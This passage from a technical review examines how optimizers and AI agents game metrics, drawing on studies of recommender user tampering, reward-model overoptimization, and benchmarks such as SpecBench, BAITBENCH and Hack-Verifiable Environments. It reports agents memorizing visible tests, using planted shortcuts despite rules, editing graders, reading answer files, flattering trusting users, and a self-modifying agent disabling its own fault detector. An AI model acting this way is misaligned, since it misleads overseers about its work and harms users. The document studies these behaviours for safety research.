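Other simulations reward a recommender directly for later engagement, so they show what a tuner with a long horizon can favour. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean changing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. Their recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Showing left-wing and right-wing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. This is a much simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found.

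With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for the next quarter and mainly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training.

The immediate loss of clicks is small relative to the possible later gain when enough of the session remains. A strongly left-wing user in the simulation initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 15 left-wing articles follow, total expected clicks rise as long as the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than two percentage points, compared with more than 30 points if only one follows.

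A cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then staying with the source that had done best. A good score therefore did not require tampering, but Kasirzadeh and Evans found that training consistently led to it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and far-sighted recommenders on the same simulated users. These users choose more predictably when they have certain preferences, so a recommender gains by moving them towards those preferences. The paper measured engagement by the preferences users had at the time. It also scored the same choices by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Low scores on these last two measures suggest that the recommender changed what users wanted.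 In some versions, training also rewarded the recommender for scoring well on these two measures.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, rewarded for all three | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, rewarded for all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

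The ordinary far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, so a long enough A/B test on engagement would select it. It also moved users furthest from their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less, so a component can change its users without any incentive to.

The far-sighted recommender also protected users best when its reward covered all three measures, probably because avoiding a gradual shift also requires foresight. Making components short-sighted can therefore remove a safeguard as well as a risk. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they warn that real users' preferences are more complex.

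### Evidence from language models

Two experiments with language models are relevant, although neither combines PBT with myopic learners. Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to manipulate simulated users, also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test that.

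In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The two steps resemble two components of a pipeline. The first step earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave it credit for the second step's reward, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

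MONA instead trains each step on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. Models trained this way got a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

Farquhar and colleagues say that, for this protection to hold, the overseer should not judge the model's actions by their observed consequences. They report that gaming across several steps can return if it does. Many composites would break this condition. *Optimas*, for example, learns each component's local reward from final scores. If those scores included delayed effects, a component could learn to cause them without getting direct credit for them.

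## Measuring how much optimization pressure a search exerts

In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training changed myopic learners' behavior only when the population was large and comparisons were frequent. The amount of selection mattered, so anyone comparing tuners needs a way to measure it.

### Keeping the best of n

Suppose the support company has a language model write n versions of the drafter's prompt independently, scores them all and keeps the best. Without the metric, it would have picked one at random. The usual measure of how far selection moves the result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

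$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Q(x) is the probability of ending up with version x without selection, and P(x) is the probability with selection. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. Discarding the worse half of all possible versions doubles the probability of each remaining version, which is one bit of optimization pressure.

For the best of n, the calculation needs only ranks. Let u be the share of possible versions that score below a given one. For a random version, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n versions do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

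$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.84 nats (2.6 bits) for n = 16 and 5.91 nats (8.5 bits) for n = 1,000. Increasing the number of candidates tenfold from 1,000 adds only about 2.3 nats.

Researchers often treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so rare that samples seldom repeat, as is likely with long prompts.

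Divergence also limits how much a search can gain. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a search with a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this limit for language-model training in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. When a search picks the best of 16 candidates, the limit is 1.92σ and the actual average gain is 1.77σ.

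### A proposer that reads the failures

The formula assumes that the same blind process generates every candidate. GEPA and the coding agents that rewrite harnesses violate this assumption because they read what went wrong before proposing the next candidate.

Suppose one in 10,000 blind rewrites of the drafter's prompt would tell the drafter to offer one fix at a time. A blind search would need about 10,000 candidates to have a good chance of finding that instruction, but a model that reads a few failed conversations might propose it on its second attempt. Estimating the optimization pressure from those two candidates gives 0.19 nats, but making a one-in-10,000 instruction nearly certain takes ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

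Working in rounds has a similar effect even without any reading. If a search keeps the best of 16 candidates and then generates 16 variations on the winner, each round can add as much as 1.84 nats. Ten rounds can therefore reach 18.4 nats with 160 candidates, compared with 4.1 nats for a single batch of 160.

*HarnessOpt-Bench*, the benchmark for automated harness search, shows that the number of evaluations can be a poor measure of optimization pressure. Ursekar and colleagues report that the median optimizer used only eight evaluation calls. Picking the best of eight independent candidates would amount to 1.2 nats, yet half of the ten combinations of model and coding tool closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score on the office-document task. Not all of this improvement comes from pressure from the metric, because the starting harnesses were simple and a strong model knows how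 to improve them before it sees any score. Isolating the metric's effect would require comparing the result with what the same model writes without feedback.

On the benchmark, optimizers that read more of the detailed records tended to gain less, so the results don't show that reading them caused the gains. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the scores for individual cases may already have been enough to locate the failures.

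### How much of a measured gain is real

A candidate can win because it is good or because its score is too high. Let its score be U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. Suppose both are independent and standard normal, meaning that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the expected quality of a candidate with score u, which in this case is

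$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = u\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{u}{2}$$

The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. Half of that is real:

| Candidates | Apparent gain | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

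The larger search finds a better candidate but overstates the improvement by more. Testing each candidate on four times as many tickets would cut the error variance to a quarter, if the error came only from which tickets were in the test. The best of 16 would then appear to gain 1.97 but actually gain 1.58.

Testing variant B on more tickets would not reveal its problem, because customers would give up on its form in any new sample too. New tickets can expose a candidate that scored well by luck, but not one that exploits a fault in the metric.

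### When the errors have heavy tails

The even split between quality and error depends on the normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the true gain disappears as selection gets stronger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

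For example, if quality is still standard normal but the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Almost every candidate that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error. True quality averages about 0.3 among candidates that score above 10, and about 0.03 among those that score above 100. With normal errors, these averages would be above 5 and above 50.

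Heavy tails also make divergence unreliable as a safety limit. In the same example, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raised this to one in 1,000 would diverge from the original by only 0.013 nats, yet it would add about 1.5 to the average score without improving quality. The limit of σ√(2K) does not apply here because it requires a light tail.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores and found no enormous rewards. They note that these results suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

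Business metrics may behave differently. Revenue per customer can have a heavy tail because a few large accounts may dominate it, but the share of tickets that stay closed can't, since each ticket counts for at most one. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a metric prevents the catastrophic case, but a capped profit measure would give a trading agent no incentive to avoid very large losses.

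Strong selection can also fail to find high-quality candidates when errors have light tails, if the error depends on quality. In another of their examples, quality is standard normal. Candidates with quality between −1 and 1 get scores with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates get exact scores. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a candidate that scores 6 is far more likely to have quality between −1 and 1 and a large positive error than to have a quality of 6, so even very strong selection mostly finds candidates with a quality of at most 1.

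### How much a test score can overstate

For the part of the error that comes from luck in the sample, Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general bound. If a candidate's score is its average over n items, then

$$\text{average overstatement} \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where σ describes the spread of the result on one item and is at most 0.5 for a pass-or-fail item. I is the mutual information between the choice of winner and the scores. It measures how much the choice depends on the luck in this particular sample, and it is zero if the company chooses in advance.

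With m fixed candidates, I can't exceed ln m. For 1,000 candidates and 200 pass-or-fail items, the bound is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1000}{200}} = 0.131$$

or about 13 percentage points. With 20,000 items it would be 1.3 points.

The typical overstatement may be much smaller, especially if one candidate is clearly the best. Suppose the same candidate would win 90% of repeated tests, with the other 999 sharing the remaining wins equally. The information is then about 1.0 nats instead of 6.9, and the bound for 200 items drops from 13 points to 5. Russo and Zou confirm in simulations that the bias shrinks as the real difference between candidates grows.

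Lee and colleagues measured a 1.7-point gain on the same 89 command-line tasks they had used for their harness search. For a fixed list of 60 harnesses, about the number in one of their typical runs, the bound is 15 points, so it can't rule out luck as the explanation for the whole gain.

### Why adaptive search can overfit more

That calculation assumes somebody wrote the list of candidates before seeing any scores. An adaptive search uses each score to decide what to try next, so it accumulates information about the sample from round to round.

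In an extreme case, a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and the system stores one answer to each, initially by guessing. It gets about 50%. The tuner flips one stored answer at a time and keeps the flip if the total score rises. After trying all 200 flips, the system scores 100%, but it still gets about 50% on new questions, so the score overstates its ability by about 50 points. For a list of 201 candidates fixed in advance, the bound on the overstatement would have been under 12 points.

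Russo and Zou show that the error can reach the order of σ√(k/n) after k adaptive rounds. The error grows only as √(ln k) for a fixed list of k candidates. They also prove that adding random noise to each reported score slows the growth in the adaptive case.

A real tuner can do this only if the composite has somewhere to store answers to particular cases. A harness with a large store of examples has much more room for them than a short prompt with general advice. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, most submitted harnesses scored lower on the test cases than the best validation score that the optimizer had seen. This drop was visible only because the search had no access to the test cases. Ursekar and colleagues caution that the test cases may have been harder, so they don't attribute the whole drop to selection.

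### Overoptimization curves

If independent normal error were the only problem, more selection would always increase true quality, though by less than it increases the score. Gao and colleagues found that true quality can also fall.

Human ratings were too expensive for their experiment, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy, either by keeping the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the results:

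$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If the gain peaked at 2 nats (the best of about 19), it would be gone at 8 nats (the best of about 8,100). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

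Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in their reward models, think the curve falls because errors and quality are related. An answer that exploits the proxy may have features that make it worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves in methods that train a model directly on preferences, and fits them with the reinforcement-learning formula. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model as an explicit proxy.

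Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n grows, the average true reward changes direction at most once. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a rise. A team measuring true quality at several values of n could therefore look for a single peak and stop there.

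Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, searching harder brings no further guaranteed benefit unless the feedback also grows. Feedback itself has strongly diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

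They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model again standing in for people, using proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gain grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

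A second check doesn't necessarily stop overoptimization. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that discard answers a learned safety model rejects, then pick the highest-scoring answer left. Selecting for a high score can amplify the safety model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of the support pipeline's drafts contain a false reassurance that the checker misses, and that such a draft always gets the highest predicted score. With one draft per ticket, 1% of customers receive a false reassurance. With the best of 16, 15% do, and with the best of 100, 63% do, even though the checker's accuracy hasn't changed.

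### Comparing four kinds of tuner

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because some of the divergence was unrelated to the reward. Conversely, a small but well-targeted change can have a large effect on behaviour.

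A rougher way to compare searches is to count the information that scores can pass to the composite. Choosing between two versions gives it at most one bit, choosing among four gives at most two, and a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one. The amounts of search below are assumptions meant to be plausible for the support company.

| Tuner | Assumed search | Best-of-n divergence for one independent batch | Most information from scores |
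|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | 100 rewrites, each accepted or rejected | 5.2 bits | 100 bits |
| Harness search | 20 rounds, each choosing among the current harness and three new ones | 4.5 bits | 40 bits |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 tickets with 12 pass-or-fail rollouts each | Does not apply | 12,000 bits |
| A year of A/B tests | 52 weekly tests of one change | 4.3 bits | 52 bits |

The third column treats all the new versions as one blind batch, which makes the three searches look nearly the same. The last column allows each round to build on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning has by far the highest ceiling because every rollout can adjust the weights. It probably stays well below that ceiling, since one reward can't show which component earned it and repeated rollouts of similar tickets give similar results.

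The ceilings for prompt and harness search don't count what a proposer learns by reading execution records, which can hold far more information than the scores. A/B tests provide few bits, but each test can draw on tens of thousands of real customers, so fewer of the results are due to luck. A year of tests is therefore good at accumulating small effects, including those of small faults in the metric.

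A blind batch with b bits of pressure can be expected to find a trick that appears in roughly one of every 2ᵇ proposals. If one prompt rewrite in 20 discouraged complaints as variant B does, finding one would take 4.3 bits, so all three searches could find one even as single batches.

Adding a planner that looks for new ways to keep customers quiet might require ten separate changes, each appearing in one of eight proposals, for a total of 30 bits. No batch in the table would find all ten by chance, but a search in rounds could, provided that each change raised the score by itself. If the planner helped only once all ten were in place, selection would not favor the first nine. A coding agent that could already write a planner could propose all ten at once, and the metric would need to supply only one bit, to accept the proposal.

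## Metric gaming found by automated optimizers

Variant B's form could have entered the support pipeline in three ways. The proposer, the model that writes new prompts, might have added the form because it predicted that tired customers wouldn't write back. The drafter, a component, might have started discouraging customers without instruction. Or the proposer might have added the form to collect better fault reports, and the form survived selection because it happened to raise the score.

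The origin of a trick helps show where the optimizing happens. If a component invents the trick while doing its task, that would support the view that the composite becomes an optimizer. But the trick may instead come from the tuning process, either because a proposer wrote it or because selection kept it by accident.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an optimizer can exploit a flaw in a metric without representing the flaw, just by keeping whatever scores highest. He describes a production system that identified defects and gave reasons for them, which were judged by another model. One change to the prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The proposer of the change may have copied the vocabulary to get more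 reasons past the judge, or because it looked like standard terminology. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

### Comparing a visible score with a hidden one

To detect gaming, researchers give the optimizer one score to raise and keep a second one hidden. The gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

For the support pipeline, the visible score is the share of tickets that stay closed, and the hidden score could be the share of customers who say by phone that their problem is solved. The original pipeline scores 70% on both and variant A scores 75% on both, so neither has a gap. Variant B has a visible score of 78% and a hidden score of 70%, a gap of eight points.

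The hidden score has to measure something other than closed tickets, since counting closed tickets among new customers would not expose variant B. The gap between the two scores is misleading if the hidden test is harder, so it shows gaming only where honest work would score about the same on both.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. The hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference solution passes every test, so the researchers treat any gap between visible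 and hidden test scores as gaming.

Coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, worked inside one of three outer loops that decided which version of a program to develop further. One loop branched from the best candidates, another refined a single version step by step, and the third did the same but always kept the version with the best visible score. Nearly all the visible scores were close to the maximum, but Claude Code's hidden scores were about 43 to 48 points lower under all three loops.

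Larger programs allowed larger gaps. The 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not remove the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. Codex had its largest gap when the loop kept the best visible score, while OpenCode, another coding agent, had its largest gap with the branching search. No loop was safest for every agent.

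Some of this gap is probably ordinary failure. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a model that can build features separately but can't make them work together would have a large gap without exploiting anything. The loop would still keep its program because it passed the visible tests, which is accidental selection. Other cases are more clearly gaming, such as the agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. The agent writes the candidates and the loop only chooses among them, so this gaming came from the agent. Zhao and colleagues report a single gap for both kinds of case, so their averages overstate deliberate gaming by an unknown amount.

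### Shortcuts planted in the data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, made the gap easier to interpret by planting a known shortcut in the visible data and removing it from the hidden data. Their agents repeatedly edited and scored a program that predicts a target y from 50 numbers x. In one task, the rows come in groups, such as several readings from one device:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_{\text{group}} + \text{noise}$$

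A program can legitimately learn β, but it can't predict the group's offset b from x, because the researchers drew b at random. The same groups appear in the training data and the visible test, however, so a program can recover b by looking up a group's average. The hidden data contains only new groups, so the lookup fails there.

In a second task, the training data contains near-copies of the visible test rows. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so no program can reliably beat 50% without cheating.

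The researchers ran seven agents 180 times each. Half the runs included a rule that warned against such shortcuts. Two language models judged each run from its full record, including the hidden score, and classified 57.1% as gaming.

| Agent | Gaming without the rule | Gaming with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
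| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's gaming rate is low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. It gamed the metric in 46.8% of the runs that logged experiments.

The rate of gaming varied widely by task. Agents gamed the metric in 82.5% of runs with shared groups and 72.5% with near-copies, but only 16.3% with coin flips. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference (56.3% with the request and 55.6% without).

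These agents write every new version and choose which to submit, as a proposer does in a harness search. Little of their gaming was accidental. Another model checked the runs that both judges had classified as gaming, and found that six of the seven agents had each shown awareness of the problem in at least 88% of its gaming runs.

"Gaming" may not be a fair word for all of these runs. Without the rule, the instructions were to optimize the visible score and didn't mention validity. Looking up a group's average is also a sensible method if the same devices will appear again in use. The 54% of runs in which agents took a shortcut despite the rule are therefore better evidence of gaming than the headline rate.

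### Research agents and game players

The kind of task mattered even more in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 17 models one session on each of 38 tasks, with up to 40 turns or an hour per session. They told the models to get a passing score and neither encouraged nor forbade gaming. An evaluator read each session's full record, with automatic checks for actions such as opening a file of test labels or changing the grader. In later experiments, the researchers reran submissions on hidden data.

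Every model gamed the metric on at least three tasks. Agents did so in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks, where they often controlled the evaluation as well as the method, and in 2.9% of sessions on tasks that required a specific working program. In one research task, every participating model built its own evaluation and graded itself.

For someone designing a tuner, the tenfold difference between the two kinds of task is more useful than a ranking of models. A proposer that can also choose the test cases or write the final report is closer to the first kind, while a harness search with a separate scoring program is closer to the second.

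Components can game a task even without an outer optimizer. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play text games with access to a folder of files, some of which offered a way to cheat, such as a hidden solution, a bug in the game's source code, or the opponent's instructions. The software recorded each time a model used one of these, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

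Across 21 games, 12 models used a planted cheat in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments, most models cheated more as the games got harder. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. When three models played ten rounds of Wordle with memory that carried over between rounds, a model that had opened the answer file once almost always opened it again.

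The rates may overstate deliberate cheating, because opening the hidden file counts as cheating even if a model only came across it while exploring. Still, a composite that contains a model that cheats could game its task before anyone tunes it, if the model has access to something it could exploit. The support drafter never sees the score or the program that computes it.

### Gaming written into prompts

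When the tuner changes only prompts, any metric gaming by the proposer has to appear in the prompt text. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) measured how often this happens. Their optimizer asks a language model which of two prompts' outputs better meets written criteria, then has a second model rewrite the losing prompt. They compared it with TextGrad, the method that passes written criticism backwards, on 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts and GPT-4o carried them out.

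TextGrad changed one request from at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. In another, it banned words that the original allowed. These edits make the checks easier to pass, but they also restrict the answer in ways the user didn't ask for. They are milder than variant B's form, because a 65-sentence answer does satisfy the original request.

GPT-4.1 checked each final prompt for gaming three times and flagged those it classified as gaming at least twice. PrefPO-Minimal is a version of PrefPO that also tells the rewriting model to make as few changes as possible.

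| Method | Prompts flagged as gaming | Length relative to original | Requests met in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had changed, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the rates themselves. PrefPO's rate was less than half of TextGrad's, and it performed almost as well, which shows that an optimizer can game the metric less and still keep most of its gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO's edits compound less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

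### Reading the trick and deleting it

If a prompt optimizer can game a metric only through instructions written in the prompt, people may be able to find and remove those instructions. Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards and, for comparison, trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning.

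The first setting used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward was higher for following the hint when there was one and for answering correctly when there was none.

In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, such as whether their floor tiles were tracking them. Notes from past conversations showed that some users trusted AI advice without checking it and others were sceptical. The reward was higher when the system agreed with the trusting users and corrected the sceptical ones.

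The third was a word game in which the model links words through familiar phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticizes its own chain. Another model graded the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score. This rewarded the model for insisting that its work was correct.

GEPA's prompts described the tricks plainly. The prompt for the second setting told the model to sort users by their history. The model was to treat a user's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction if the user consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm it as objectively true if the user relied on "blind trust". The prompt also listed technical-sounding words to use.

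In all three settings, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent gaming described the gaming. Models trained by reinforcement learning to game at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. In the second setting, their reasoning sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's idea, but very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the gaming instructions and keep the rest, which included useful instructions GEPA had learned, such as how to structure a response. The flawed reward and the rate of gaming fell, and the true reward rose. There is no comparable way to remove one strategy from trained weights and keep another.

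In these experiments, the proposer wrote the gaming strategy and the component carried it out. The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because the researchers chose settings where a model can game the metric without writing out its reasoning. In a programming task that requires planning, a trained model's reasoning might reveal more of the gaming.

### What readers can miss

In a few cases, phrases left over after the main instruction was deleted still caused some gaming. After one deletion in the hint setting, the prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy answers from hints that looked like grading scripts. In the second setting, a leftover list of technical-sounding words led the model to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A careful person might notice these phrases, but neither contains an instruction to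 game anything.

An optimized prompt also won't describe gaming that the component already did before tuning. In an early version of the word game, the untuned model often left out the requested criticism, so GEPA's prompts didn't need to mention the trick. The researchers had to ask for criticism more forcefully before the optimized prompts mentioned it.

The best-documented case of gaming in rewritten code was also readable, but looked like ordinary maintenance. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the results and keeps an archive of versions to build on. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in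 the model's own text, the model had imitated a call.

The score ran from 0 to 2. One version reached 1.67 by improving the log and removing some of the fake calls. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, but the fault remained.

The agent had instructions not to change the markers, so a strict reviewer could have rejected the edit. But it couldn't see the checking code, and its comment on the edit gave an engineering reason: to "use structured format instead of text markers". It may have been trying to defeat the check, or it may have reorganized the log for the stated reason and defeated the check by accident. The researchers found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the checking code, which suggests that some of it was deliberate, though not necessarily in this case.

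A reader can't always predict what a prompt will do. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to search for prompts that make a model fail. The resulting prompt kept the task description and the required answer format but added distracting material. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. An ordinary search would discard such a prompt, but the experiment shows that readable text can greatly reduce accuracy without contradicting the task.

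Gaming is also harder to spot in long prompts. TextGrad's prompts were nearly 15 times as long as the originals, and on some other tasks they reached about 10,000 characters. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers who see only the finished code and scores miss some exploits that resemble ordinary research choices.

Wahi uses a small numerical model with five possible outputs to show that limiting a tuner to prompts doesn't necessarily limit the harm. The average true value of the outputs is 0.31 before tuning. In one version, the scorer overrates rare, poor outputs. A restricted kind of change, meant to represent prompting, then raises the true value to 0.60, while picking the best of thousands of samples drives it towards 0.10. In another version, the scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The same restricted change then raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 but cuts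 the true value to 0.04. Prompts are poor at producing rare behaviour, but they can easily make a model do more of what it already does.

Readable instructions also have less influence on behavior when a tuner trains the weights as well. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small Qwen3 models trained to shift another model's beliefs, with the size of the shift as the only reward. Before training, a prompt that defined honest and manipulative strategies reduced the manipulative ones by 6.2% for one model and 13.8% for the other. The reduction did not last through 100 steps of training, so someone who read only the prompt would have wrongly expected the trained models to persuade honestly.

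Developers still have a reason to train weights, because in two of the three settings that Biddulph and Carroll studied, reinforcement learning earned more reward than any prompt. Part of the gap may come from gaming that is hard to put into words. They narrowed the gap by showing GEPA examples of the trained model's behaviour, which also turned some of that model's strategies into readable text. A company could use prompt search to find out what behaviour a metric rewards before training a model on it.

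Metric gaming by prompt search is easier to catch when the proposer had to write the trick into the prompt and the added text is short enough to read closely. The evidence doesn't show that a composite with readable prompts has no hidden tricks.

### A bad metric or a goal

A flawed metric and a search are enough to explain most of these cases. The clearest evidence comes from deleting the prompt instructions to game that GEPA had used to raise the reward. After the researchers removed them, the component mostly stopped gaming and the flawed reward fell. The gaming that remained came from text left in the prompt. The component didn't look for another way to earn the reward, and it could hardly have done so, because only the optimizer saw the scores. Its prompt explains its behavior without assuming it had a goal of its own.

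The proposers behave more like systems with a goal. Many of the agents in *BAITBENCH* recognized the shortcut and used it despite a rule against it. In the 51 sessions where Huang and colleagues could identify the first sign of gaming, it came a median of 71% of the way through. That timing would fit agents that try honest methods first and turn to gaming when those fall short. Many agents may instead have taken an opportunity when they found one, since in 27 of the 51 sessions the annotators linked the change to something the agent had observed, such as exposed test labels.

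These agents were also instructed to raise a score or reach a threshold, so the goal came from their prompts and did not require outer tuning. In 42.9% of *BAITBENCH* runs, agents did not take the shortcut, including on tasks with the same structure as ones where they had taken it. Prasad and colleagues describe this as a tendency that varies by chance, which is weaker than a fixed aim.

The game players are the closest example here of a goal-directed component. Making a game harder made it more difficult to win honestly, and most models responded by cheating more often. Their weights were frozen, and their goal came from the game's instructions. A prompt optimizer could therefore give a capable component a goal by adding one sentence. GEPA's prompts came close to this when they included maximizing reward, though they also specified the method.

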